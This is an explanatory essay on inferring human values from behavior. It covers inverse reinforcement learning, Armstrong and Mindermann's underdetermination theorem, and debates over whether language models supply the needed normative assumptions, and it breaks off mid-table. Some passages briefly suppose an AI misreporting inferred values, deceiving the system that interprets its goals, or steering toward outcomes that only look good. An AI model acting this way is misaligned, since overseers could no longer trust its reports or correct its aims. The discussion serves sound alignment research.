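# Can language models' folk psychology tell us what people value from what they do?

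## Why behavior alone does not reveal values

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs, desires, emotions and mistakes. A man runs toward a bus as it pulls away, and everyone watching assumes he wanted to catch it and set out too late. He might instead have wanted to miss it and timed his run accordingly. Both explanations fit what the bystanders saw equally well, but they think only of the first.

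Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is machine learning's version of the bystanders' task. A program receives a record of what someone did and estimates a reward function, which states numerically how much that person values each outcome or action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and the program searches for behavior that scores well on it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem for agents that behave optimally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

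A route planner can produce good routes even if its reward function is wrong about what travelers want. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish using IRL to imitate a skill, which requires only useful behavior, from the much harder aim of learning a person's preferences, which requires the inferred preferences to be the true ones.

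### From rewards to behavior

A person's behavior does not determine their reward function, even if they never make a mistake. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this degeneracy and treats it as the key issue. Many reward functions make the same behavior optimal, and a reward function that is zero everywhere makes all behavior optimal. Part of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each does not change the ranking of outcomes. Experiments can resolve another part. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that an observer who sees the same agent in two sufficiently different environments can recover its rewards up to a constant.

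Such proofs assume that the observer knows how rewards turn into behavior. For people, nobody does. The usual stopgap is noisy rationality (or Boltzmann rationality), the model on which people choose better options more often, with a parameter β for how reliably they do so. For a single choice, the probability of option $a$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta R(a')}}$$

where $R(a)$ is the reward for $a$ and the sum runs over all the options. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the best option approaches certainty. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives the same formula for whole sequences of actions, with the reward as a weighted sum of features of the sequence.

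Economists use an equivalent formula but interpret it differently. Rawat and Rust explain that in economists' models, every choice is optimal for the person who makes it and looks random only because the observer cannot see all of that person's reasons. Some of the IRL literature treats the same apparent randomness as error. So when someone takes the apparently worse option, they may have preferred it for reasons the observer cannot see, or they may have chosen it by mistake, and the formula cannot be used to tell which.

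Neither account handles the mistakes people make repeatedly, such as anchoring on irrelevant numbers, forgetting, and discounting the future inconsistently. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete theory of how preferences produce behavior would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioral psychology. The models in use are far simpler, so they are wrong to some degree about any real person.

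Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what remains if the observer assumes nothing about how rational the person is. They write π for the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. A planner, $p$, is whatever turns a person's reward function into behavior, including all their biases and errors. A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed behavior form a decomposition of it:

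$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who wants to infer an agent's reward function $R$ and already knows its policy π perfectly. This assumption favors the observer, who has nothing left to learn by watching the agent.

### What the theorem establishes

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that produces the policy from the reward function. The proof uses a planner $p$ that returns the policy $\pi$ whatever reward function it is given, so $p(R) = \pi$ for every $R$. They call the proof trivial, but the theorem implies that behavior places no restriction on what a person values. This is called underdetermination, meaning that many decompositions into a planner and a reward function fit the same behavior equally well. Moving the person to a new environment resolves the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues studied, but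 it does not necessarily resolve this one, because the policy already covers every situation.

Three decompositions are available for any person whatever, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

- The indifferent planner with zero reward, $(p_\pi, 0)$. The person values nothing and does all these things anyway.
- The greedy planner with a reward for whatever the person did, $(p_g, R_\pi)$. The reward $R_\pi$ is 1 for the action the person takes in each situation and 0 for any other, and the greedy planner selects the action with the highest immediate reward. Every slip was exactly what the person wanted.
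- The same pair with both parts negated, $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$. The person dislikes each thing they do and takes it every time because it is the worst option by their own lights.

A sensible decomposition of behavior into a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ can also be negated. Define $-p$ as the planner that treats any reward function as $p$ would treat its opposite, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is the observed policy. Any account of a person's aims therefore has a mirror image that fits their behavior equally well, in which all their aims and all their skill in pursuing them are reversed.

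### Cake every evening

Suppose that a woman chooses cake over salad on thirty evenings in a row. Here are three explanations in the planner-reward form.

| Pair | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | How she chooses | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cake, competent | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward | Cake, every time |
| Prefers salad, always errs | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward | Cake, every time |
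| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes cake regardless | Cake, every time |

These match the three degenerate pairs. When there is only one kind of decision to explain, "likes cake, competent" is both the common-sense reading and the greedy pair. The two differ once the record covers more of her life, because under the greedy pair, dropping the plate also counts as a success.

Each pair gives the thirty cakes a probability of 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the data:

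$$\frac{P(\text{likes cake} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{prefers salad} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{1}{1} \times \frac{P(\text{likes cake})}{P(\text{prefers salad})}$$

An observer who starts with odds of 45 to 1 in favor of "likes cake, competent" will have the same odds after thirty evenings or thirty thousand, so all of the observer's confidence comes from the starting odds.

Making the cake harder to get does not show which explanation is right. If the nearest cake is now two miles away and she walks to get it, both still fit. Under "likes cake, competent", she wants the cake more than she minds the walk. Under "prefers salad, always errs", every reward changes sign, so she enjoys the walk but dislikes the cake more than she enjoys the walk, and she chooses the worse option, as she always does.

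Assuming noisy rationality does not let us infer values from behavior alone. With β = 2, someone with the cake-lover's rewards picks cake on 88 percent of evenings and someone with the salad-lover's rewards on 12 percent. Each cake then multiplies the odds in favor of liking cake by $e^2$, about 7.4, and thirty cakes multiply them by roughly $10^{26}$. But only the product of β and the reward enters the formula, so a salad-lover with β = −2 predicts the thirty cakes exactly as well as a cake-lover with β = 2. The evidence for liking cake is therefore overwhelming only if β cannot be negative, a rule that *Robots That Know What to Ask* also adopts for its own rationality parameters. The rule is sensible, but it is an assumption about people, and if the woman is trying to diet and gives in every evening, it leads to near certainty in the wrong answer. Armstrong and Mindermann point to earlier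 work by Evans and colleagues on this failure, which occurs because repeated mistakes, unlike noise, do not average out over many choices.

The choice among these explanations matters when an assistant orders her dinners, though not when it only predicts them. If she likes cake and the assistant acts on "prefers salad, always errs", she loses one unit of reward every evening, and the assistant treats her protests as further errors. If she prefers salad and the assistant acts on "likes cake, competent", she loses the same amount, and the assistant has made it easier for her to give in to cake. An assistant that assumed she was indifferent would order whatever was cheapest.

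An assistant that could not tell the pairs apart might toss a coin each evening to choose between cake and salad. It would lose half a unit on average whichever she liked, and no other plan could guarantee a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result from a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, by which whatever an agent does without knowing the reward function, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

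The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a physics theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. No observation could favor either theory, and nobody needs to choose between them to make predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can be just as impossible to tell apart, yet lead to very different worlds if an AI maximizes one rather than the other. A commenter on the post gives the example of coffee and heroin. On one account, a coffee drinker does not really want coffee and drinks it because of some limitation. By the same kind of reasoning, people who have never tried heroin really want it, since they would act as if they wanted it after a dose, and their abstinence is a mistake.

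### Whether simplicity can choose

In the angel case, most people use Occam's razor and keep the simpler theory. Most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper explains why this does not work for inferring values from behavior.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. In the shortest decomposition that fits the person's behavior, running the planner on the reward function produces π. A few more instructions can turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. In one, the planner ignores the reward and returns π. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever π prescribes, and the planner maximizes it. The third puts a minus sign on both the planner and the reward of the second. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest decomposition. The same reasoning shows that any decomposition and its mirror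 image are nearly equal in length.

How much "slightly" means depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct decomposition of a particular person is the single character "0" and every other decomposition takes pages, and Occam's razor would then pick the correct one. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, one in which the conversions above never add more than a constant $c$. This requirement comes close to assuming the conclusion, but the assumption is mild, since most ordinary languages can take a maximum with a short loop. They acknowledge that defining a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem.

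The size of $c$ matters more than the phrase "comparable complexity" suggests. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of length, so a gap of ten bits already means odds of about a thousand to one. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, objected that the constant could be large and that the submitted version gave no upper bound for it. This objection has some force against the indifferent and greedy pairs, but much less against the mirror image, which adds only the two minus signs. I think the most secure mathematical result is that the razor barely distinguishes a person's values from their exact opposite.

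To show that the razor picks a wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the claim that a decomposition people would find reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones. They label this a conjecture and support it informally, because a formal definition of "reasonable" would come close to solving the whole problem. Their main argument is that a reasonable decomposition has to contain the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people's behavior must include the size of the effect for each product. The degenerate decompositions contain no such numbers, because in each of them the person either never errs or errs completely at every step. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists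 have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behavior without finding one.

The conjecture that the reasonable decomposition is more complex than the degenerate ones is weaker than it looks. A decomposition can be very complicated and still be the shortest program that generates human behavior, because the behavior is very complicated too. If a brain contains something like a set of aims and a set of imperfect methods for pursuing them, the shortest program for its behavior may use the reasonable decomposition, which would make the degenerate pairs slightly longer. The NIPS reviewer called an earlier form of the assumption strong and unjustified, but found the reply convincing enough to raise the paper's score. If the conjecture is false, the razor does better than the paper suggests, but the mirror image of the reasonable decomposition is still almost as simple, because it differs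 by only two minus signs.

Other versions of the razor have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favors the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting the planner alone favors the greedy one. Requiring planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect hybrids to take their place. Whether this applies to the simplicity penalties engineers use in practice is less clear. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's plain-language version of the result, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and regards it as suggestive for other simplicity penalties.

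### Adding what behavior leaves out

Asking the woman what she wants does not solve the problem by itself, because her answer is another action that the policy covers. "I wish I had eaten the salad" is evidence that she prefers salad only if the observer assumes that she is sincere and knows what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident play that he has the better hand. The call fits both explanations, even though their reward functions are exact opposites. An observer could tell them apart by reading Alice's reasoning if it were like a program with clearly named variables. But neurons are not labeled, so the observer would also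 have to interpret what they represent.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a practical way around this problem, which is to collect behavior on tasks where the rewards are known and train a model to infer reward from behavior. This works to the extent that somebody can supply the rewards, which is easy enough for a game with a score. But when someone eats cake at dinner, whoever labels the reward must already have decided whether eating it was a preference or a lapse.

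Armstrong and a commenter on his post disagree about whether a few obvious facts about people would be enough to infer their values from their behavior. The commenter describes picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich with it, when he could have stabbed himself. He argues that this rules out any reward function on which he wanted to be stabbed, and that more examples like it would rule out most of the dangerous ones. Armstrong agrees that any particular bad reward function is easy to reject, but replies that a great many others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He concludes that someone who keeps adding examples until only the right one is left has in effect written it by hand. The commenter was not persuaded, and the theorem does not settle the dispute, because it shows that some assumptions are necessary but not how many. Both accept that the sandwich counts as evidence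 only together with the premise that people seldom set out to do themselves the worst harm available.

Such a premise is a normative assumption. It concerns what people value or what counts as rational, and we cannot infer it from observed behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for one to David Hume's argument that statements about what is the case do not, by themselves, imply what ought to be.

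The paper ends with a puzzle. Its theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, yet people constantly judge one another's motives and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Observing behavior and preferring simple explanations could not produce that agreement, so people must share other assumptions. They could still be false, since people with a common prejudice also agree, and judgments of what is rational vary from person to person. But people rely on these assumptions, in the form of folk psychology, whenever they write about each other, which is why some researchers now look for them in language models.

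## The view that language models already supply the missing assumptions

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word in a large body of human writing. In January 2023, Stuart Armstrong argued that these programs had already picked up the normative assumptions needed to infer people's goals from their behavior. He still accepted the theorem he had proved with Mindermann, that nobody can infer a person's goals from behavior alone. But people express their normative assumptions throughout the text they write, so he thought a program that needed those assumptions could get them from a language model.

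### One bad move in two games

Armstrong was replying to Stuart Russell, who had questioned whether the theorem mattered much in practice. Russell pointed to a game that Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won against IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. Kasparov's moves are compatible with the theory that he was trying to lose and was so bad at it that he won. Russell thought this theory was ridiculous, and Armstrong agreed. The best explanation for any weak move Kasparov played is that he made a mistake.

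Kasparov won this game but lost the rematch it was part of, and in *There's No Shame in Losing to a Machine*, Kasparov (2017) writes of licking his wounds afterwards. People assume that he wanted to win both, and they don't infer this from the results, since they would have assumed it before he touched a piece.

Armstrong gave a counterexample from his chess games against his young daughter. He sometimes tried to lose, without making it too obvious, to give her confidence. Now and then he failed because he could not get her to see the trick he had left open for her. So he had tried to lose and won by mistake, the same story that is absurd when told about Kasparov.

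The two cases differ in context. Kasparov was playing in public with $700,000 at stake. Armstrong imagines him playing his daughter at home for 700,000 Monopoly dollars, and doubts that he would play his strongest chess. Both currencies are colored paper, so an observer has to know already which one people care about.

Armstrong then tried the two contexts on GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. In one prompt, Kasparov was playing Deep Blue for the prize and moved his queen to d3 when d4 would have been better. Armstrong asked for a best guess about whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3's answer was that he definitely did, given his passion for chess, the money and the prestige. In the other prompt, Kasparov made the same inferior move against his young daughter. GPT-3's answer was that nobody could be sure, but that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game than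 about winning.

Armstrong reported that GPT-3's answers to a few other examples were also sensible. In one, a narrator grows red in the face and shouts insults at some people, and GPT-3's answer was that he did not seem to want to help them. Armstrong asked whether any context would change that, and the reply was that he might have been trying to help if they had done something wrong and he wanted them to see it.

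This evidence is thin and now old, since OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-3. The daughter prompt stated that Kasparov was trying to encourage her to play, which gave away much of the answer. His match against Deep Blue is famous enough that GPT-3 could have repeated what journalists wrote about it without inferring anything. Armstrong claimed only that the model had some judgment and that its successors would have more. How closely current models agree with people has to be measured, and this report covers those measurements later.

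One commenter repeated the test on two versions of GPT-3. Text-davinci-003 gave the same sensible answers that Armstrong had got, while the original davinci produced a wide range of creative text that was no use for this purpose. The commenter attributed the difference to human feedback. OpenAI had used people's ratings of text-davinci-003's answers in its post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

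The original model may have learned the same attributions but treated the question as the opening of a document that could continue in any direction. In that case, post-training only made the knowledge easier to elicit. Alternatively, the raters may have added assumptions of their own. Comparing the probabilities davinci gave to "yes" and "no" in the two contexts would have helped to decide between these explanations, but the commenter compared only the generated text.

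If the raters did add something, it matters what their ratings were for. Coyne (2026) observes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely make this explicit. Raters may be extending the designers' own judgments about what a model should output, or they may be supplying independent evidence about moral, social or other facts. If they are extending the designers' judgments, a model's explanation of why Kasparov moved his queen is weaker evidence about people, because it partly reflects what a company wanted its product to say.

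### Why a text predictor learns about motives

The case for Armstrong's view depends on what a program has to learn to predict human writing well, not on GPT-3.

Suppose a story reads, "Tom had promised to call his mother. At midnight he looked at the clock and". The next word is much more likely to be "swore" than "smiled". To predict this, a model needs to somehow represent that Tom wanted to call and forgot. In an advice column, a reader describes drinking every night, and the columnist distinguishes what the reader wants from what the reader keeps doing. A witness testifies that the driver never saw the cyclist. A colleague remarks that Martin only laughs at the boss's jokes because he wants a promotion. In each case the writer makes an attribution, a claim that a person has a certain belief, desire or motive, or made a certain mistake. A model that did not learn which attributions writers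 make about which actions would predict all of these texts badly.

This gives the model information that the observer in the theorem lacks. That observer knows everything a person would do and nothing else, so it cannot separate the person's aims from their errors. Human text contains behavior together with other people's interpretations of it, in which they distinguish aims from errors. *Supervised Reward Inference* needed somebody to decide which behavior was a preference and which was a lapse. Novelists, diarists and columnists have been making such decisions for centuries, and have made far more of them than any research team could pay for.

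The theorem still holds because writing is also behavior, so the degenerate explanations apply to it too. Someone who writes "she really wanted the salad" might value nothing and type such sentences anyway. To use the text as evidence about the woman, we have to assume that writers' attributions are right often enough to rely on, and no amount of text can establish that.

But this assumption can be stated in one sentence. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* argues that a simple normative assumption may be enough to single out a person's reward function, even if that function is highly complex. On the present view, the model has already learned the size of each bias in each situation from text, so the engineer has to add only the assumption that the text is roughly reliable. The theorem can therefore still be true but matter less in practice.

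Armstrong had considered a related idea in *Normative assumptions*, which asks why we should not define people's values by what people say about them. He cautioned that people lie, mislead and have biases. A language model reduces this problem somewhat because it learns from more than each person's account of themselves. If Martin denies that he wants the promotion, the training text also includes writing by many people like Martin's colleagues, who explain how far such denials can usually be believed. This corrects for an individual's lies, but not for a mistake about human motives that nearly every writer makes.

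Another commenter on Armstrong's proposal thought that ordinary factual knowledge about where people come from could supply what was missing, without any normative assumption. Natural selection produced people, so their rewards should be related to reproductive success, and their decision-making should be efficient, if imperfect, in the environment that shaped it. Such facts would make some decompositions more probable than others, but they don't show that people value what evolution favored. An older research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, notes that people who learn the evolutionary function of sex do not suddenly come to abhor contraception. Evolutionary history doesn't settle whether a couple using contraception is satisfying their preferences or malfunctioning, though ordinary writers answer that question without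 hesitation.

### Asking for the goal, or working back to it

Researchers can use what the model has learned in two ways. In direct readout, they describe the behavior to the model and ask for the goal, as Armstrong did with Kasparov. In inversion, they ask the model how likely the behavior would be under each candidate goal, then apply Bayes' rule to find which goal the behavior supports.

In the comments on Armstrong's proposal, Sören Mindermann, the theorem's other author, raised the idea of inverting the language model. He pictured the model as a map from goals to behavior. One would observe what a person does, run the map backwards to find the reward function or functions that would have produced that behavior, and train a new system to pursue them better than the person can.

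Here is how inversion would work for the queen move. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that there are two candidate goals, to win or to lose without its being obvious, and two kinds of move, the best one and a slightly inferior one. An engineer gives the language model a description of the player and his goal and obtains these probabilities:

| Goal | Best move | Slightly inferior move |
|---|---|---|
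| Win | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Lose discreetly | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The engineer also asks how probable each goal is in each context before anyone has moved. Say that the model gives "win" a probability of 0.99 against Deep Blue and 0.20 against the daughter. Kasparov then plays the inferior move. Against Deep Blue, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{win} \mid \text{move}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.10}{0.99 \times 0.10 + 0.01 \times 0.40} \approx 0.96$$

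and against the daughter

$$P(\text{win} \mid \text{move}) = \frac{0.20 \times 0.10}{0.20 \times 0.10 + 0.80 \times 0.40} \approx 0.06$$

A player trying to lose is four times as likely to make the inferior move as one trying to win, so the move is evidence against "win" in both games. It makes little difference in the game against Deep Blue because the context already made the player's goal nearly certain.

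More moves can outweigh the context. If Kasparov plays nine best moves and one inferior one against his daughter, the evidence favors "win" by about 9.6 to 1, and the probability that he wants to win rises from 0.20 to about 0.71. In the cake example, thirty evenings of data were uninformative because every explanation predicted cake with certainty. Kasparov's moves are informative because the language model supplies what the theorem calls the planner, a description of how people with a given goal tend to play, including their mistakes.

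The mirror image is a Kasparov who wants to lose but always chooses as if he wanted to win. He plays the inferior move with probability 0.10, the same as a Kasparov who wants to win, so no number of moves will change the odds between the two. Only the starting odds can rule him out, as the theorem implies. A language model would presumably give him very low starting odds, since writers almost never describe someone who always acts against their own aims.

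Mindermann had several questions about making this work. He asked how to represent the reward function, since a language model needs it in words, but the system that will eventually pursue it needs something closer to a formula that assigns a number to each outcome. He asked whether a language model could handle a person's true reward function, which is probably too complicated for anyone to have written down. He also asked how to invert a language model in practice, and what to do when several reward functions explain the same behavior.

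Armstrong answered that no inversion was necessary, because the model already turns a description of behavior in the prompt into a description of goals in its output. Mindermann doubted that this would be reliable. He argued that sentences inferring what someone wanted from what they did are rare and often wrong or incomplete, because goals are harder to describe than behavior. He thought that more varied behavior could then resolve the ambiguity among reward functions, which is reasonable once the language model has fixed how goals lead to actions. Armstrong asked whether Mindermann meant inverting the model mathematically or just prompting it differently. Armstrong himself planned to ask a chatbot what a person prefers, how to check that prediction and what further information would help.

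Asking the model directly is easier than inversion, and it lets the model mention a goal that nobody thought of. Inversion uses Bayes' rule, which compares only the goals on the engineer's list. If Kasparov wanted to show his daughter a particular opening, neither "win" nor "lose discreetly" is correct, but the calculation will still divide all the probability between them.

Inversion can also go wrong because a language model assigns probabilities to texts, and people write about what they find worth mentioning. An article about a championship may report a grandmaster's one blunder and skip thirty sound moves, so the model may overestimate how often grandmasters blunder. This error cancels when one compares goals if writers overreport blunders equally whatever the player wants, but not if they report blunders mainly in stories about people who are trying to win.

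In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues trained language models to run literally backwards, predicting text from right to left. Given the end of a passage, such a model predicts what came before it. The models had 2 and 7 billion parameters and were trained on 435 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Yin and colleagues report that they develop abilities that ordinary models lack, including abductive reasoning, which works from an outcome to a likely explanation.

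This still falls short of what Mindermann wanted. The words before an action in a text may not describe its motive, since many stories reveal the motive afterwards. Like direct readout, a reverse model also combines the probability of the goal with the probability of the behavior given the goal, so an engineer could not inspect the two separately, as they could in the chess calculation.

### What GPT-4 did and did not settle

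Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made a much broader claim about GPT-4. He addressed it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who had long argued that it would be hard to make advanced AI act on human values. Barnett thought part of this problem had turned out to be easier than they expected.

He meant the part called value identification, the problem of giving a machine an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. Yudkowsky had illustrated it with a wish to get one's mother farther from the center of a burning building, which a genie could grant by throwing her out. The wish omits that she should be alive and unhurt, along with many other conditions. Soares had used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

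Barnett observed that GPT-4 generally does what people intend by their requests and usually gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. He concluded that one could ask such a model whether an outcome is good and use its answers as a value function about as accurate as an average person. He distinguished this from merely understanding human values, because a machine that understood them might still lie about them or stay silent, whereas anyone can read GPT-4's judgments. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that it had solved the problem completely.

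Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent machine to have trouble predicting human judgments. The hard part, he said, was getting values into the machine's preferences, and success at prediction did little to help with that. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need them but has a more serious problem. Soares pointed to his own paper on value learning, where he had warned in the abstract that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. Another reply from MIRI's side was that bad predictions give a machine a reason to correct its false beliefs, but a machine with the wrong preferences may still predict the world perfectly well.

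Whether a language model cares about people has little bearing on whether it can infer what they value. Suppose an assistant consults a language model only to decide whether the woman in the cake example likes cake or keeps giving in to it. The model's judgment must be correct and the engineer must be able to extract it, but the model does not need to care about her. Caring matters only if the model has aims of its own that lead it to misreport what it has inferred.

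MIRI's side replied that a program could always have dialed a random phone number and asked whoever answered what was good, and nobody would call that progress on alignment. Critics of Barnett's argument found this persuasive. Defenders of his position objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks the context of the decision, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision. The comparison is rather encouraging for inferring motives. A stranger on the phone would be a good judge of whether Kasparov wanted to beat Deep Blue, but no earlier program could ask a stranger a million such questions.

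Soares also raised an objection that does bear on inference. He thought the difficult part of specifying values had always been finding concepts that remain good when something optimizes for them very hard, rather than knowing that you should call an ambulance when Alice is in labor and your car has a flat tire. He recalled Yudkowsky's example of a machine trying to determine whether its goal is what people value or what they approve of. The machine could construct an outcome that looks good to people but isn't, and see how they rate it. Judgments that are accurate in ordinary cases can fail badly in a case that a machine has searched for.

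Barnett answered that GPT-4 grasps moral nuances far beyond ambulance calls and is nearly as good as ordinary people at picking out what is worth aiming for. He asked Soares to name something people could do that models would not be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on data through 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do, to see whether it would come up with something like the idea that they should work out what people would want on reflection. He conceded that this would test the relevant ability only tangentially.

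How much Soares's objection matters depends on what one does with the inferred values. An assistant that chooses between cake and salad will rarely encounter a flaw in the model's judgment, because it considers only two options, both of which millions of people have written about. A system that searches billions of possible plans for the highest-rated one is likely to find plans that the model overrates.

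Barnett's evidence also concerns what people in general value, which leaves a gap even for modest uses. Almost everyone wants their mother out of the fire unharmed, and a model can get this right without being able to distinguish one person's preferences from that person's mistakes. GPT-4's sensible answers about burning buildings are only indirect evidence that it could determine whether this particular woman eats cake because she likes it.

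### Words, the world and new situations

Armstrong attached two caveats to his proposal. The first concerns symbol grounding, the connection between words and the things they stand for. A language model works on descriptions. It may write sensibly about "human flourishing", but a machine that acts on its advice will do harm if "human" or "flourishing" refers to something different in the system than it does for people.

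Commenters thought Armstrong was worrying too much. One argued that text reflects the world it describes. "Dogs are mammals" is more common than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are in fact mammals, so a model that learns such regularities well enough has learned about dogs. Armstrong replied that a machine could have an accurate picture of the world and still be under pressure to distort the words in its goal, because "ensure human flourishing" is much easier to achieve if the meaning of the words can change. The commenter answered that this could happen only if the system pursuing the goal also controlled how the goal was interpreted. Armstrong thought that separating the two roles would not be enough, because the system pursuing the goal could then deceive the one interpreting it.

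The Kasparov prompts show a more immediate version of the problem for inferring motives. The prompts described the queen move to GPT-3 as suboptimal, so someone had already worked out the better move and put the comparison into words. A video of the game would show only a hand moving a piece. Models that accept images can write the description themselves, but someone still has to check it, and a description such as "he let her take the bishop" already includes a judgment about his motive.

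Armstrong's other caveat is that nobody has a definition of "human" or "flourishing" that covers every future situation, so a machine would have to extend the concepts as people would. He calls this concept extrapolation. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, gives the examples of extending "mass" after learning that special relativity is true and deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. One commenter expected that concepts which reflect real divisions in the world would extend well by themselves. Another doubted that flourishing was such a concept, because people already mean different things by it, and suggested aiming only for changes that everyone could accept.

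The concept of a mistake also needs to be extended to new situations. Suppose a man lets software write all his letters to his oldest friend. He may have found a good way to keep in touch, or he may be letting the friendship lapse, which he would regret. A model can learn shared views about cake, drink and chess with children because writers have had centuries to form them. But writers have had only a few years to consider cases like this man's, and they do not yet agree.

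## The view that the problem returns when the assumptions are extracted

Writers disagree even about cases they have had centuries to consider. When a woman eats cake every evening, one advice columnist tells her to enjoy it and another tells her that she is comforting herself and ought to stop. If the training text includes both columns, the assumption that the text is roughly reliable doesn't tell an engineer which columnist to believe. Extraction means getting a usable set of attributions out of a language model, by prompting it, reading its internal states or inverting its predictions. A skeptic can argue that whoever does the extracting has to make the same kind of assumption that the model was supposed to supply:

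1. Human text contains conflicting attributions for the same behavior.
2. A model that predicts text well can produce all of them, because each is a likely continuation of some passage.
3. To get one answer, somebody has to choose a prompt, a voice, a way of averaging answers or an internal state to read.
4. Skill at predicting text does not make that choice, since a good predictor can continue both columns equally well.
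5. The choice therefore depends on an assumption about whose attributions are right, which the text cannot supply. That is a normative assumption.
6. Asking the model whose attributions are right takes another prompt, so the argument starts again from step 3.

Step 6 makes this a regress. None of the steps shows that the choice is hard or that a poor choice does much harm, and the best replies focus on those gaps.

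Step 4 holds even though models have default answers, because an engineer who accepts a default has still made a choice, without examining it. If the engineer simply asks why the woman eats cake, the model will give an explanation. In a raw text predictor, that explanation depends largely on how often people have written each possible one, and people who enjoy their cake probably write about it less than people who worry about it. In a chatbot, the explanation also depends on the judgments of the people who rated its answers in post-training.

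### Judgments of rationality vary

Much of the evidence for step 1 is in Armstrong and Mindermann's own paper. They collected it to support their conjecture that a reasonable decomposition is complex. They argue that such a decomposition must include many choices that the person's behavior does not determine.

They cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviors. Miller attributed these to contrasting cultural ideas of what a person is, not to differences in what the two groups knew. If she was right, giving both groups more facts about the woman would not make them agree about her.

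People within one culture also disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is the Allais paradox. In its usual version, people first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million. Many take the certain million and then the 10 percent chance of $5 million. Let $u_1$ and $u_5$ be the values a person puts on the two prizes, with nothing worth zero. If the person maximizes expected value, the first choice implies

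$$u_1 > 0.89\,u_1 + 0.10\,u_5, \quad \text{so} \quad 0.11\,u_1 > 0.10\,u_5$$

and the second implies $0.10\,u_5 > 0.11\,u_1$, which contradicts it. An observer can conclude that one of the choices was a mistake, without knowing which. Or the person may value certainty for its own sake and have made no mistake at all.

When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the paradox in 1974, their participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for one of the answers. Schuman and Ludwig found in 1983 that even the order of survey questions can change how people assess their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a decomposition also contains information about whoever made it, including their culture, their personality and how the issue was presented to them. They therefore reject the shortcut of adopting people's own assessments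 of their rationality.

These studies establish that people disagree, but not how often. Allais built his problem to cause trouble, and hardly anyone disagrees about the man running after a bus. So step 1 is true of some share of human behavior, and it could be a small one. (How much models' answers vary in practice is something researchers have measured separately.)

### Whose voice answers

An engineer can ask a model to explain the thirty cakes as the woman herself would, or as a friend, a therapist or a critic of her habits would. Suppose that the model gives these answers, with invented probabilities:

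| Voice | Account of the thirty cakes | Probability that she really prefers salad |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | She works hard and likes cake | 0.2 |
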